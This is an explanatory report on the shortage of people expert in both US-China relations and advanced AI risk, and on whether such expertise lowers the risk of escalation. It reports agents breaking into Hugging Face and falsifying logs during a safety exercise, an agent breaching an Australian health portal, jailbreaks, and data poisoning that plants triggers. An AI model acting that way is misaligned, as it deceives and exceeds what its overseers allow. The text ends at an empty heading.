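# Joint expertise in US-China relations and advanced AI risk: why it is scarce and how it could be built

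## What joint expertise in US-China relations and AI risk is, and how few people have it

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are based in the United States and China. Both governments want the economic and military advantage these systems may bring, and both say publicly that the systems pose dangers. They have held occasional talks on the subject since 2024, and in September 2026 they announced another round, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Anyone preparing for such talks has to understand both how the two countries deal with each other and how advanced AI could cause serious harm, subjects that people usually learn separately.

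Joint expertise means working knowledge of both US-China relations and AI risk. A person who has it is a dual specialist, but a team can also have it if its members cover both fields between them. Dual specialists seem to be very rare, though the two published figures are guesses and count different things. There is no agreed test for joint expertise, so it is most useful to define it by what a person must be able to do.

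### What the China side requires

A China specialist is someone trained in China's language, politics or foreign relations. The specialist's most basic task is to read a Chinese policy document and judge what kind of text it is, which is harder than it sounds. Two groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted a comprehensive AI law. The drafts look like legislation, and one is available in English. But Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference List*, point out that both are unofficial proposals, and that the Chinese legislature's most recent plan did not include an AI law for drafting in 2025. They also warn about China's main security standard for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, translated an early draft that differs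 from the final standard, so someone who depends on English can end up analysing wording that China never adopted.

A specialist would also need to know the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The revised version grades risks and covers the loss of human control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing on the officials and agencies involved in both capitals, treats it as the nearest thing China has to an official list of the risks from the most advanced AI. The framework is a standards committee's work and not a law, which readers need to keep in mind when quoting it as "China's position".

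Knowing who makes the decisions in China is a different skill from reading, and an American would learn little about it from the list of delegates at talks. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks, but according to an Asia Society briefing it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that run AI policy at home. One of those bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose registration system is the main hurdle for companies that want to offer a generative AI service. Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, oversees it through a party commission, and Asia Society expects warnings about AI from that side of the system to reach the top quickly. The planning commission, the industry ministry, the police and the armed forces also have their own stakes in AI.

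The China AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its name can also mislead, because it sounds like a counterpart to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models. Several of the network's members test models, but the network itself does not. Its influence in Beijing can only be inferred. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a speech by Xi as a hint that the group may be influencing the leadership's thinking.

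A specialist also needs to know the record of past negotiations. The record on AI is short, but its exact wording matters. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and in Lima that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A specialist would notice the expansion from nuclear weapons to every military use, and would want to see the Chinese wording before relying on an American official's television interview.

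Wagner and colleagues, who have backgrounds in China studies, warn that Chinese AI policy is very hard to understand deeply, even for people who know the language and have lived in the country.

### What the AI side requires

Advanced AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from highly capable AI through loss of human control, misuse, accident or military use. Knowing roughly how companies make these systems helps explain why such harms are a real concern.

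A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developers start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. They have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjust the numbers to reduce its errors. They then train it by rewarding answers and actions that people or other programs rate as good. They often connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A system like this is called an agent. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line, so developers find out what it can do largely by testing it, and they sometimes find abilities they didn't aim for.

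Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Milder cases have already occurred. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a 2026 safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs in a way that would have hidden the break-in. The incident shows that agents can leave the bounds of a test and interfere with the evidence, though it is far milder than the scenario that worries researchers most, in which people permanently lose the ability to correct a far more capable system.

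Misuse is simpler because someone deliberately uses a model to attack a network or get help with a weapon. An accident causes harm that nobody intended. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an AI-driven cyberattack that nobody ordered and that shuts down a hospital. Military use covers AI in weapons, intelligence and command, where a wrong output or the speed of the system could start or widen a conflict. The categories overlap, since a military system can have an accident, and an AI specialist has to be able to say which of them an event belongs to and how sure anyone can be of that.

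That depends on understanding how AI models are tested. CAISI evaluates models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and encouraged developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Asia Society describes all three arrangements and notes that CAISI has expertise but no power to stop a release.

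Such tests can show that a model is able to do something, such as write a working attack on a piece of software, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not do it with the prompts, tools and time the testers had. Similarly, a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users may still find a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request that gets past the refusal. Asia Society reports that US officials took that possibility seriously enough to use export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A person with joint expertise who is told that a model passed its safety evaluation should therefore be able to ask which evaluation, under what conditions, and who had access to what.

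The question of access to AI systems also requires both kinds of knowledge. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a system's safety properly without access to it. This is a reasonable technical claim, since an outsider who sees only published scores cannot check how hard the testers tried. Asia Society observes that officials in Washington can easily take the same argument as pressure to hand over sensitive American technology. An AI specialist who doesn't understand US-China relations might simply accept the argument, and a China specialist who knows nothing about testing might simply reject it. Someone with joint expertise could ask what kind of access a useful test needs, and whether a narrower kind would be enough.

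### Who uses it

Governments have the most direct need for this expertise. Ahead of his trip to Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent listed the aims of the new talks. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they include sharing best practice for testing advanced models and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. The Treasury doesn't traditionally test models. Asia Society says that Bessent's small staff will be stretched, and that the people in both governments who understand model testing mostly lack authority. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that for the incident line, the two sides would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff.

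The need is less visible in AI companies. Someone with a China background can tell a Western laboratory how Chinese officials and researchers are likely to take its announcements. But *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that the leading laboratories may rarely advertise such jobs.

Joint expertise is easiest to find in think tanks. Helen Toner, who heads CSET, says in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that China specialists work throughout her team, some for their language skills and others for particular subjects. Analysts from CSET and two similar organisations have testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Some of the same people also organise dialogues. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer*, Singer co-directs its China AI Initiative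 and convenes Track II dialogues, meetings of non-officials from two countries on a policy question. On the Chinese side, Concordia AI is the most active link between the two countries' AI safety communities, according to Asia Society.

### How many people have it

Singer also gave the smaller of the two published estimates. In July 2024, when he was director of the Oxford China Policy Lab, he estimated that fewer than ten people had deep expertise on China, the United States and AI. He was speaking on an episode of the Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Singer and Patja (2024), *Scott Singer on AI and US-China Relations*, in response to the host, Kevin Frazier, who supposed that outsiders would imagine "dozens and dozens" of such experts. Singer said that plenty of people now touch on the subject, because AI experts keep encountering China and China specialists keep encountering technology.

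Singer counted only people who understood the US-China relationship, the development of AI inside China, and both the diplomacy and the technology. He left out governments, where he thought the numbers probably varied a good deal from country to country. He almost certainly meant to include the United States, although his phrase "U.S. allies and partners" literally excludes it, since later in the conversation he spoke of "the 10 who are thinking about U.S.-China AI". The estimate excludes experts in China. His list of skills does not mention loss of control or misuse, so it fits joint expertise only approximately. Some of his ten may know Chinese AI policy and the chip trade very well but know much less about AI safety testing.

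Singer was making an informed guess in conversation, and he offered no list of names or method. He was well placed to guess. DigiChina's *Scott Singer*, a profile at Stanford University, lists talent in China-facing and technology policy among his research interests. He also told Frazier that he had been unable to use much of what people in the field had told him off the record, because so few worked on China and AI that readers could have identified the speakers. But the lab he directs trained people to fill this gap, which gives him some reason to see it as large. His estimate also counts only people with "deep" expertise, and more people would qualify if working knowledge were enough.

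80,000 Hours arrived at the larger figure by multiplication. Its best guess was that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, meaning the policies, rules and institutions that steer AI. It guessed that less than 10% of them were actively trying to improve coordination between China and the West. So:

fewer than 1,000 people × less than 10% = fewer than 100 people

Both inputs are upper bounds, so their product is too, and the true number could be much lower. According to a footnote, the 10% is based on an October 2021 count at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where 3 of 60 staff, affiliates and fellows worked on China-related topics. That is 5%, which would give 50 people out of 1,000, so the 10% evidently includes a margin.

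The 5% estimate needed a margin of error because it rests on only three people out of 60, and one more hire would have raised it to nearly 7%. Even if the two organisations had been a random sample of the field, which they were not, that count would be statistically compatible with a true share of about 1% to 14%, or roughly 10 to 140 people in a field of 1,000. The wording is also inconsistent. The footnote counts people who work on "China-related topics", which could include studying China as a rival, while the main text is about improving coordination. A few lines later, "less than 100" becomes "around 100".

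A bigger problem is the figure's age. The guide gives it "as of 2021", but the surrounding text cites Chinese policy documents from 2025 and lists institutions "as of 2026". An earlier edition, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, gives the same estimate in the same words, alongside older examples. The newer edition updates the evidence of Chinese interest in AI safety but not the head count. A reader who quotes "fewer than 100" as a current number is using an estimate that was about five years old by late 2026.

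The two figures measure different things. 80,000 Hours counted people by the job they do, so its hundred would include a programme manager who arranges visits between Chinese and British laboratories, even if she knew little about model testing or the Politburo. Singer counted people by the depth of their knowledge, and one of his ten might spend the whole week on export controls and never work on coordination. The hundred also covers the whole world and includes policy practitioners, while Singer left out government and China. Both guesses could therefore be right, and dividing one by the other would not give the share of people in the field who are experts.

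Nobody appears to have published a newer count. A search for one from 2025 or 2026 found no survey of the field and no combined staff list. The field has probably grown since 2021, since Carnegie now has an initiative devoted to Chinese AI and CSET employs a range of China specialists. But the overall supply of China specialists may be shrinking. Fewer Americans now study in China, and China-US Focus reports a warning from the US-China Education Trust, a nonprofit that promotes exchange between the two countries, that the United States could run critically short of such specialists within a decade. The data are thinnest for governments. The closest available figure is Singer's recollection, in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, that fewer than about 45 British officials had a professional command of Chinese, and he was not sure whether that meant the Foreign Office or the entire civil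 service.

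## The case that joint expertise lowers the risk of misreading and escalation

People who see value in having more dual specialists argue that the United States and China each sometimes take the other's actions to be more hostile, more coordinated or more advanced than they are, and that responding to the mistake gives the other side a real reason for alarm. They think people with joint expertise could catch such mistakes when reading the other side's texts and signals, judging whether a step is a safety measure or a competitive move, drafting proposals that need the other side's agreement, and interpreting events quickly in a crisis. They rarely claim that experts can end the rivalry between the two countries.

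### The security dilemma applied to AI

The argument starts from the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. According to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), a state that builds weapons or forms alliances to make itself safer tends to make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone ends up more hostile and no safer.

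AI makes this worse because outsiders can't easily see what a rival has or what it is for, and because the same ability often serves both defence and attack. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, gave Congress's US-China commission an example in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (April 2026). A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them, but until everyone has installed the repairs, the same knowledge lets attackers in. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model off the open market and given selected defenders early access. Americans saw this as a precaution, but from Beijing's position, a rival had a powerful hacking tool that no Chinese expert could examine, along with thousands of newly found flaws. Lohn said that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. So the precaution gives China a motive for theft, and a theft would justify more secrecy.

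Sihao Huang, then a technology policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, described a military version to 80,000 Hours in 2024. Suppose an autonomous weapon sometimes kills the wrong people but reacts in a fraction of a second, while a human operator needs minutes. If China deploys it, the United States may feel forced to follow, although both would prefer that nobody used it. Huang called this a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, better understanding alone would not help, as some illustrative payoffs show (higher is better for each country).

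| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It automates and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival automates | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, automating pays one point more whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, the better choice depends on what the country expects. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Then:

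value of holding back = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

value of automating = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is the better choice when p is above one half. A government that puts the chance at 60% will hold back, but if a mistranslated speech or an inflated report of the rival's progress lowers its estimate to 40%, it will automate. Misreading can therefore cause an arms race between two countries that would both rather avoid one. If the governments really are in a prisoner's dilemma, experts would have to help change the payoffs instead. Huang suggested linking AI to other issues on which the two sides can trade concessions, and finding ways to verify what each is building.

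### Reading texts and signals

The best-documented misreading is of the national AI plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many Western observers mistook it for the sudden start of a centrally directed bid for supremacy and concluded that their own governments had to catch up.

Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, disputed that reading in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris 2020), he said the plan continued a long series of Chinese science and technology plans. Companies and local governments were already pushing AI forward, so Beijing was partly following them. Ministries, companies and local governments also had their own strategies, which sometimes conflicted with Beijing's. China had not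 overtaken the United States, and Chinese writers did discuss AI safety and ethics.

Ding also found that Chinese strategists at the time thought their own country had fallen behind. The Obama White House had issued three papers on AI in 2016, and the strategists already regarded Japan as a robotics superpower. Americans thus took a plan that came out of China's fear of lagging as proof that China was ahead. It is harder to show that the mistake did damage. Some of the alarm may also have been convenient because, as Ding noted, interest groups can ask for more money by saying that their country is losing.

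Someone with only one kind of expertise would have caught only part of this. A China specialist would have recognised the plan as one of many, but might not have known how to judge the claims about capability. Ding himself had trouble judging capability. His index put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's, and used the number of mobile phone users as a rough measure of how much data China had. He later said that the number of phone users is a poor guide to who has a head start in self-driving cars, and that he would now compare the countries one subfield at a time. An AI specialist might have seen that problem sooner, but could not have followed the Chinese debate in which the strategists worried about falling behind. Roughly 60% of what Ding read on Chinese AI was in Chinese.

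Corrections also go out of date. In the Brookings Institution's *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass, who directs its China centre, wrote that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% in 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind. Anyone who still repeats the estimate of "half" is misreading China in the opposite direction.

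### Telling a safety measure from a competitive move

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*, so a translator has to choose the English word from the context. When the word follows "AI", it can refer to preventing a model from harming people, protecting it from hackers, or stopping it from producing text that the Communist Party considers a threat. An AI specialist who reads "AI safety" in a translated rule may think of loss of control when the passage is about censorship. A China specialist can dismiss a passage that is about loss of control as the usual language of political stability.

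The ambiguity affects Chinese readers of English texts too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and British commentators argued about what the new name meant for the institute's priorities. A Chinese translator could translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, which would hide the change from Chinese readers.

A policy can have commercial, political and technical motives at once. China's block on American AI services looks like a way to protect its own companies, and the party's wish to control information is another obvious motive. Lohn pointed out that Chinese officials also have a technical reason for caution. American researchers have shown that slipping just 250 documents into a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on cue. A China specialist who had never heard of such triggers might see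 only protectionism and censorship in the ban, while an AI specialist might accept the technical reason and overlook how well the ban also serves Chinese companies and the party.

### What Beijing is racing for

Disagreement about China's motives is widest over its ultimate aim. American officials often describe AI as a race that one country will win. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". For many American developers, the goal of the race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do essentially any mental task a human can. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing has the same goal.

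Kyle Chan of Brookings said on the same programme that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but mainly want to spread it through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Lohn similarly told the commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable system regardless of cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes. He warned against assuming that China shares America's fixation on the most advanced systems. As evidence he cited the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had said that China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Two years earlier, Huang had noticed that Chinese companies were spreading scarce computing power over four or five rival models and undercutting each other on price.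 A state bent on reaching AGI first might have pooled the chips for one big training run.

There is also evidence for a race. Hass expects the leading laboratories in both countries to push towards AGI in parallel. Huang himself said that the idea of "winning" the technology race strongly motivates the Chinese government, and that engineers in Shenzhen are anxious to catch up. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, agreed that talk of a race oversimplifies, but thought racing was more "baked into the dynamic" in China. He said American politicians use talk of a race more to justify policies they already want. Lohn's testimony also covers the billions of dollars' worth of chips that smugglers have brought into China, and complaints by OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic that Chinese developers train copies on the output of American models.

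Much of this evidence fits either a policy of putting AI to wide use or a race to AGI. Chan also said that American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' computing power and make it harder for them to train models on an American scale. A country that wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also build cheap, efficient models and talk about applications. China's refusal to buy the chips is better evidence because it was a choice. But Lohn suggests that Beijing may fear relying on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis, and a government preparing for a long race would have the same fear. The evidence that Beijing's policy favours wide use seems stronger than the evidence for a state-led sprint to AGI, but it is a much weaker guide to what Chinese laboratories would do with plenty of chips.

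If Washington believes Beijing is racing to build AGI when Beijing is actually trying to spread the use of AI, Washington may cut back safety testing to protect a lead that Beijing is not contesting. The opposite error would leave Washington unprepared for a Chinese breakthrough. Hass warns that if both governments see AI only as a race, each will treat everything the other does as a threat.

### Drafting proposals that the other side can accept

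In his Brookings essay, Edelman recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in both capitals were nearly convinced that the other side was putting AI in or near the command of its nuclear weapons, even though everyone knew that AI was unreliable at the time. In his account, they assumed the worst about a new technology and the worst that was plausible about their adversary's instincts. An agreement on AI also needs wording that both governments can sign and that is technically meaningful.

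The presidents' statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear decisions addressed that fear. Edelman credits unofficial dialogues with helping to produce it, and notes that Beijing has long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture. The wording probably made agreement easier, since it required neither side to reveal anything about its forces or admit inspectors. But without such measures, nobody can check whether the two governments keep their word. Patricia Kim, writing in the same collection, says that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric.

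An AI specialist working alone would probably start with verification. Huang, for instance, wants ways to check whether the other side is training models beyond an agreed threshold. That makes technical sense, but Lohn mentions that members of Congress have proposed collecting location data from exported chips to catch smugglers. A Chinese official who is offered chip monitoring in the name of safety could reasonably suspect that it would serve the same purpose. A China specialist working alone might find a phrase that both sides would be willing to sign, such as "human control", without asking whether it covers an officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

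Proposals can also fail because they offer the other side too little. Huang argues that China would have less reason to race if it believed that coming second would not be a disaster, so the United States should make credible promises to share the benefits of advanced AI. American negotiators may not find such offers easily. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of the psychology of US-China rivalry by Allison Abbe, a researcher at the US Army War College, reports that Western observers tend to see a negotiation as the division of a fixed pie.

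### Interpreting events in a crisis

Suppose an AI agent running on servers in China breaks into the network of an American power company. Lohn described a similar attack that has already happened, in which a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them against real targets. A person launched that attack, but a future agent might go beyond its instructions. Officials in Washington would then have to work out whether someone had ordered the attack or the agent had exceeded its instructions, while politicians demanded a response.

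An AI specialist could examine the agent's actions for signs that it had strayed from its task. That specialist might not know whether the company running it worked for the Chinese military, or whether a Foreign Ministry denial reflected what the security services knew. A China specialist could help with both questions, but might regard "the system did it by itself" as an obvious lie.

Psychological research gives some reason to think that officials would misread the other side's actions. According to Abbe, when the motive for an action is unclear, American observers tend to attribute it to the actor's fixed character or beliefs, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. That habit would lead Americans to mistake an accident for a deliberate act. Time pressure, fatigue and a sense of threat also push people towards fast, automatic judgement. In *Shooting from the Hip*,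 Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuition leads people towards retaliation and careful thought leads them towards diplomacy. Their evidence came from four studies, including an experiment with time pressure.

Groups may not correct the error. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when they received new information. If White House crisis meetings work the same way, an expert who joins after the first discussion will have much less effect than one who was there from the start. These studies make the danger more credible, but they did not test whether people with joint expertise would judge better.

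Huang's most extreme scenario is set in 2040. An American AI system is about to start speeding up AI research. A leader in Beijing is convinced that this would make the United States dominant forever and considers a nuclear strike to prevent it. To defuse this, American officials would need to know how close the system was to speeding up research and what Chinese leaders believed about it.

### Whether seeing the other side's view calms people

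In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested whether people become less hostile when they look at a dispute from their rival's perspective. They ran parallel survey experiments with members of the public in the United States and China to compare how each side saw the other. Scott Singer applied the results to AI in his interview with Frazier and colleagues, where he recalled, without being certain, that the scenario involved the South China Sea.

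The researchers found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation. According to the published abstract on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the exercise can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. Someone who imagines the rival's point of view may conclude that the rival wants something dangerous, and so see a reason to be firm.

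Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, also found that the sense of threat was not easily reduced. They surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, prompting them to think about four things that scholars expect to reduce the security dilemma: whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, how much the two economies depend on each other, the existence of nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily made respondents feel less threatened.

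The results are milder where the two countries face a shared problem. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, a study of 6,292 respondents, found that prompting people to take another country's perspective modestly raised their support for international cooperation on climate change and nuclear non-proliferation, whether the partner was China or India. The whole effect came from people with weak ties to a political party. In AI, keeping terrorists from using a model to build a weapon resembles non-proliferation, while a contest over military AI is closer to the disputes in which perspective-taking can backfire.

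These experiments tested ordinary citizens, and officials might react differently, but a 2022 analysis by Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The experiments count against empathy as a remedy more than against expertise, because imagining a rival's view is not the same as knowing it. Abbe recommends perspective seeking, in which analysts look for information that could prove their assumptions wrong. For example, an analyst could learn from Chinese sources that the strategists of 2017 thought they were behind, instead of just trying to think like Beijing. Still, the experiments did not test whether accurate information about the other side's AI calms people, and it presumably would not if it showed that Beijing really was sprinting towards AGI.

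### What the case assumes

Joint expertise can lower the risk of conflict only if misreading is a real cause of danger. Yoder and Haynes, who study the security dilemma in laboratory experiments, describe it as conflict between states with benign intentions that wrongly distrust each other. If one of the states has aggressive aims, the distrust is justified and a more accurate reading will confirm it. Van Jackson, a scholar of Asian security, says in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, that he is unsure whether American and Chinese intentions are defensive. He still thinks that spirals of action and reaction could start a war even when the deeper causes lie elsewhere. Abbe cites research in which misperception played a prominent part in earlier conflicts, but we cannot infer from this how large a part it plays in the rivalry over AI.

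The case also assumes that decision-makers listen to experts. The most relevant evidence comes from *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, 2024), which analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more a discussion was dominated by advisers who were readier to use force, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after accounting for the president's own leanings. So advisers can change what presidents do, but the study measured their readiness to use force, not their knowledge, and a well-informed adviser may still lose the argument to a more forceful one.

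## The case that interests and leaders decide, not the supply of experts

Sceptics doubt that more specialists in both US-China relations and advanced AI risk would change much between Washington and Beijing. They argue that the two governments clash because they want the same thing, that a few powerful people decide what each country does about it, and that specialists are worse judges than their reputation suggests. Some add that talks can help a rival gain information or time.

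### Competing for the same lead

VOA reports that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze on AI development would therefore keep China in second place, while a limit that let China catch up would end the US lead. Both governments can see this, so experts have no misunderstanding to correct.

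Accurate knowledge can even make a race more likely. In the assurance game described earlier, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Better information from experts may raise an overly suspicious government's estimate from 40% to 60%, so that it holds back, but it may also lower an overly trusting government's estimate from 60% to 40%, so that it automates. The second correction makes that government safer but adds a country to the race. Experts calm the rivalry only if governments are too suspicious more often than they are too trusting, and nobody seems to have measured which mistake is more common on AI.

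China's nuclear build-up gives some support to each side. In 2021 foreign researchers using commercial satellite images found three new missile silo fields with room for more than 300 long-range missiles. *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus, 2025) reports that Chinese officials still deny that these are silos and call them windmills. Better information showed that American worries were justified. But Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that Washington had recognized China's ambition but overlooked its insecurity. Many American experts suspected that Xi wanted an arsenal to match America's. Zhao found no evidence for this in Chinese leaders' statements and thought that fear of American hostility drove much of the growth. If he is right, Beijing has not settled on a final number, and foreign governments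 could still influence it.

Zhao also found that Chinese leaders have lost faith in persuasion and increasingly believe that only greater Chinese power will change American behaviour. An expert who explains Beijing's concerns well in Washington won't do much to shift that belief.

The argument from interests is weaker for accidents, because neither government gains from a confrontation over an attack that nobody ordered. VOA mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect a hostile act, but Chinese officials might well have suspected one if the same agent had entered a ministry's network in China. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. So conflicting interests probably limit what experts can do about the pace of AI development much more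 than what they can do about a misread incident.

### Who listens in Beijing

Even correct analysis is useless if the leader never hears it. Zhao gives two reasons why China's nuclear experts have lost influence as Xi has centralised power. Xi demands absolute loyalty, so experts have a strong incentive to echo his plans rather than question them. Stricter secrecy also keeps most of them from knowing what the government is considering.

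Around 2016 Chinese experts were still debating whether the country needed more nuclear weapons, but Xi's interest in a stronger arsenal made the debate irrelevant. When some senior civilian experts later questioned heavy spending on silos, the military's view prevailed and the doubters went quiet. Many experts learned of the expansion only when foreigners revealed it, and many general security specialists then dismissed the reports as Western disinformation. An American who consulted those specialists would have heard a sincere but wrong account of Chinese policy.

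Leveringhaus also finds that the community of nuclear experts has shrunk and lost influence since 2012. She points to retirements, travel limits during and after the pandemic, and tighter party control of universities. She warns that the experts who meet foreigners in future could be younger, closer to the party line and less informed about strategy. She cites Zhao on several of these points, so her account is not fully independent of his. Zhao still held this view in 2026, when, according to Semafor, he wrote that many top officials and experts were uninformed about nuclear strategy.

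The armed forces are a partial exception. Zhao thinks their influence has grown because Xi welcomes strategists who ask for more weapons. But military officials face the same pressure to agree with him, so a general who wants fewer missiles probably keeps quiet.

AI may differ from nuclear weapons because companies and universities build China's AI models. State secrecy therefore hides less from AI experts, and Beijing needs them to explain what the models can do. There is also a hint in one of Xi's speeches that China's AI safety network may have reached the leadership. But Zhao describes the same silence among experts in public health, also a civilian scientific field, who could not challenge the "zero COVID" policy because Xi had personally endorsed it. Chinese AI experts may have influence only until Xi commits to a policy they think is wrong.

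### Who listens in Washington

American experts have lost jobs as well as influence. The National Security Council coordinates foreign policy for the president. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026), a former official's account of the council, describes the mass removal of career staff on the third day of Trump's second term and more firings that April and May. In May 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to cut the council's staff of 350 by about half. UDN's *美反中情緒高／美對中決策圈 排除中國通*, a Taiwanese article on the exclusion of China specialists from American decisions, puts the final number of staff at 50.

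Other departments lost people too. The State Department fired its top experts on the South China Sea in July 2025, according to NHPR's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025). *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) criticises the removal of two key officials from a Commerce Department office that dealt with Chinese technology. A larger supply of specialists would not have prevented these losses, because the government already had these people and chose to remove them.

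Trump also overrules the advisers he keeps. In late 2025 Pentagon officials showed him a draft defence strategy that called China the top security threat, and he ordered a rewrite, according to Mint's *Trump once talked tough with China. Now he’s playing nice*. Political Wire's *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes his senior advisers feuding as they flew to Asia with him in November 2026. They disagreed over whether friendly relations and economic deals with China are worth the security risks. Trump said that one adviser wanted friendship with Beijing and another wanted "a blowup". A better translation of a Chinese policy document would not settle this dispute, because the advisers disagree about what matters most.

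Political Wire's *Trump Displays an All-Male Lineup of Aides On Asia Trip* (2026) names seven officials who met the Chinese delegation on that trip, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the trade representative and the ambassador to China. None of them holds a post devoted mainly to AI. The list reveals little about who briefed them, but it does show how far most specialists are from taking part in such meetings.

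Yet Trump's tariffs support the claim that misjudging China is dangerous. In the spring of 2025 he raised tariffs on Chinese goods to nearly 150%. Beijing responded by stopping most exports of rare earths, minerals that American factories need for missiles, electric vehicles and many other products. Mint reported that this surprised Trump's team. One analyst told Responsible Statecraft that Trump seemed to be relying on advisers who thought the United States had "all the leverage". The episode doesn't show that a shortage of specialists caused the mistake, since the State Department's large layoffs came three months later. More likely, the people making the decision did not ask the specialists or did not believe them.

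Experts probably matter most once a leader wants an agreement and someone has to work out its terms. Trump wanted a summit with Xi in the spring of 2026. UDN, citing American and British press reports, says that Chinese officials were frustrated because they could not get enough detail from the White House about what he wanted to discuss. The National Security Council's senior director for Asia did not take part in the preparatory talks in Paris. Thin staffing made it harder to follow through on the president's decision to talk. We can't tell from this whether better preparation would have produced a better agreement.

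### Whether specialists judge better

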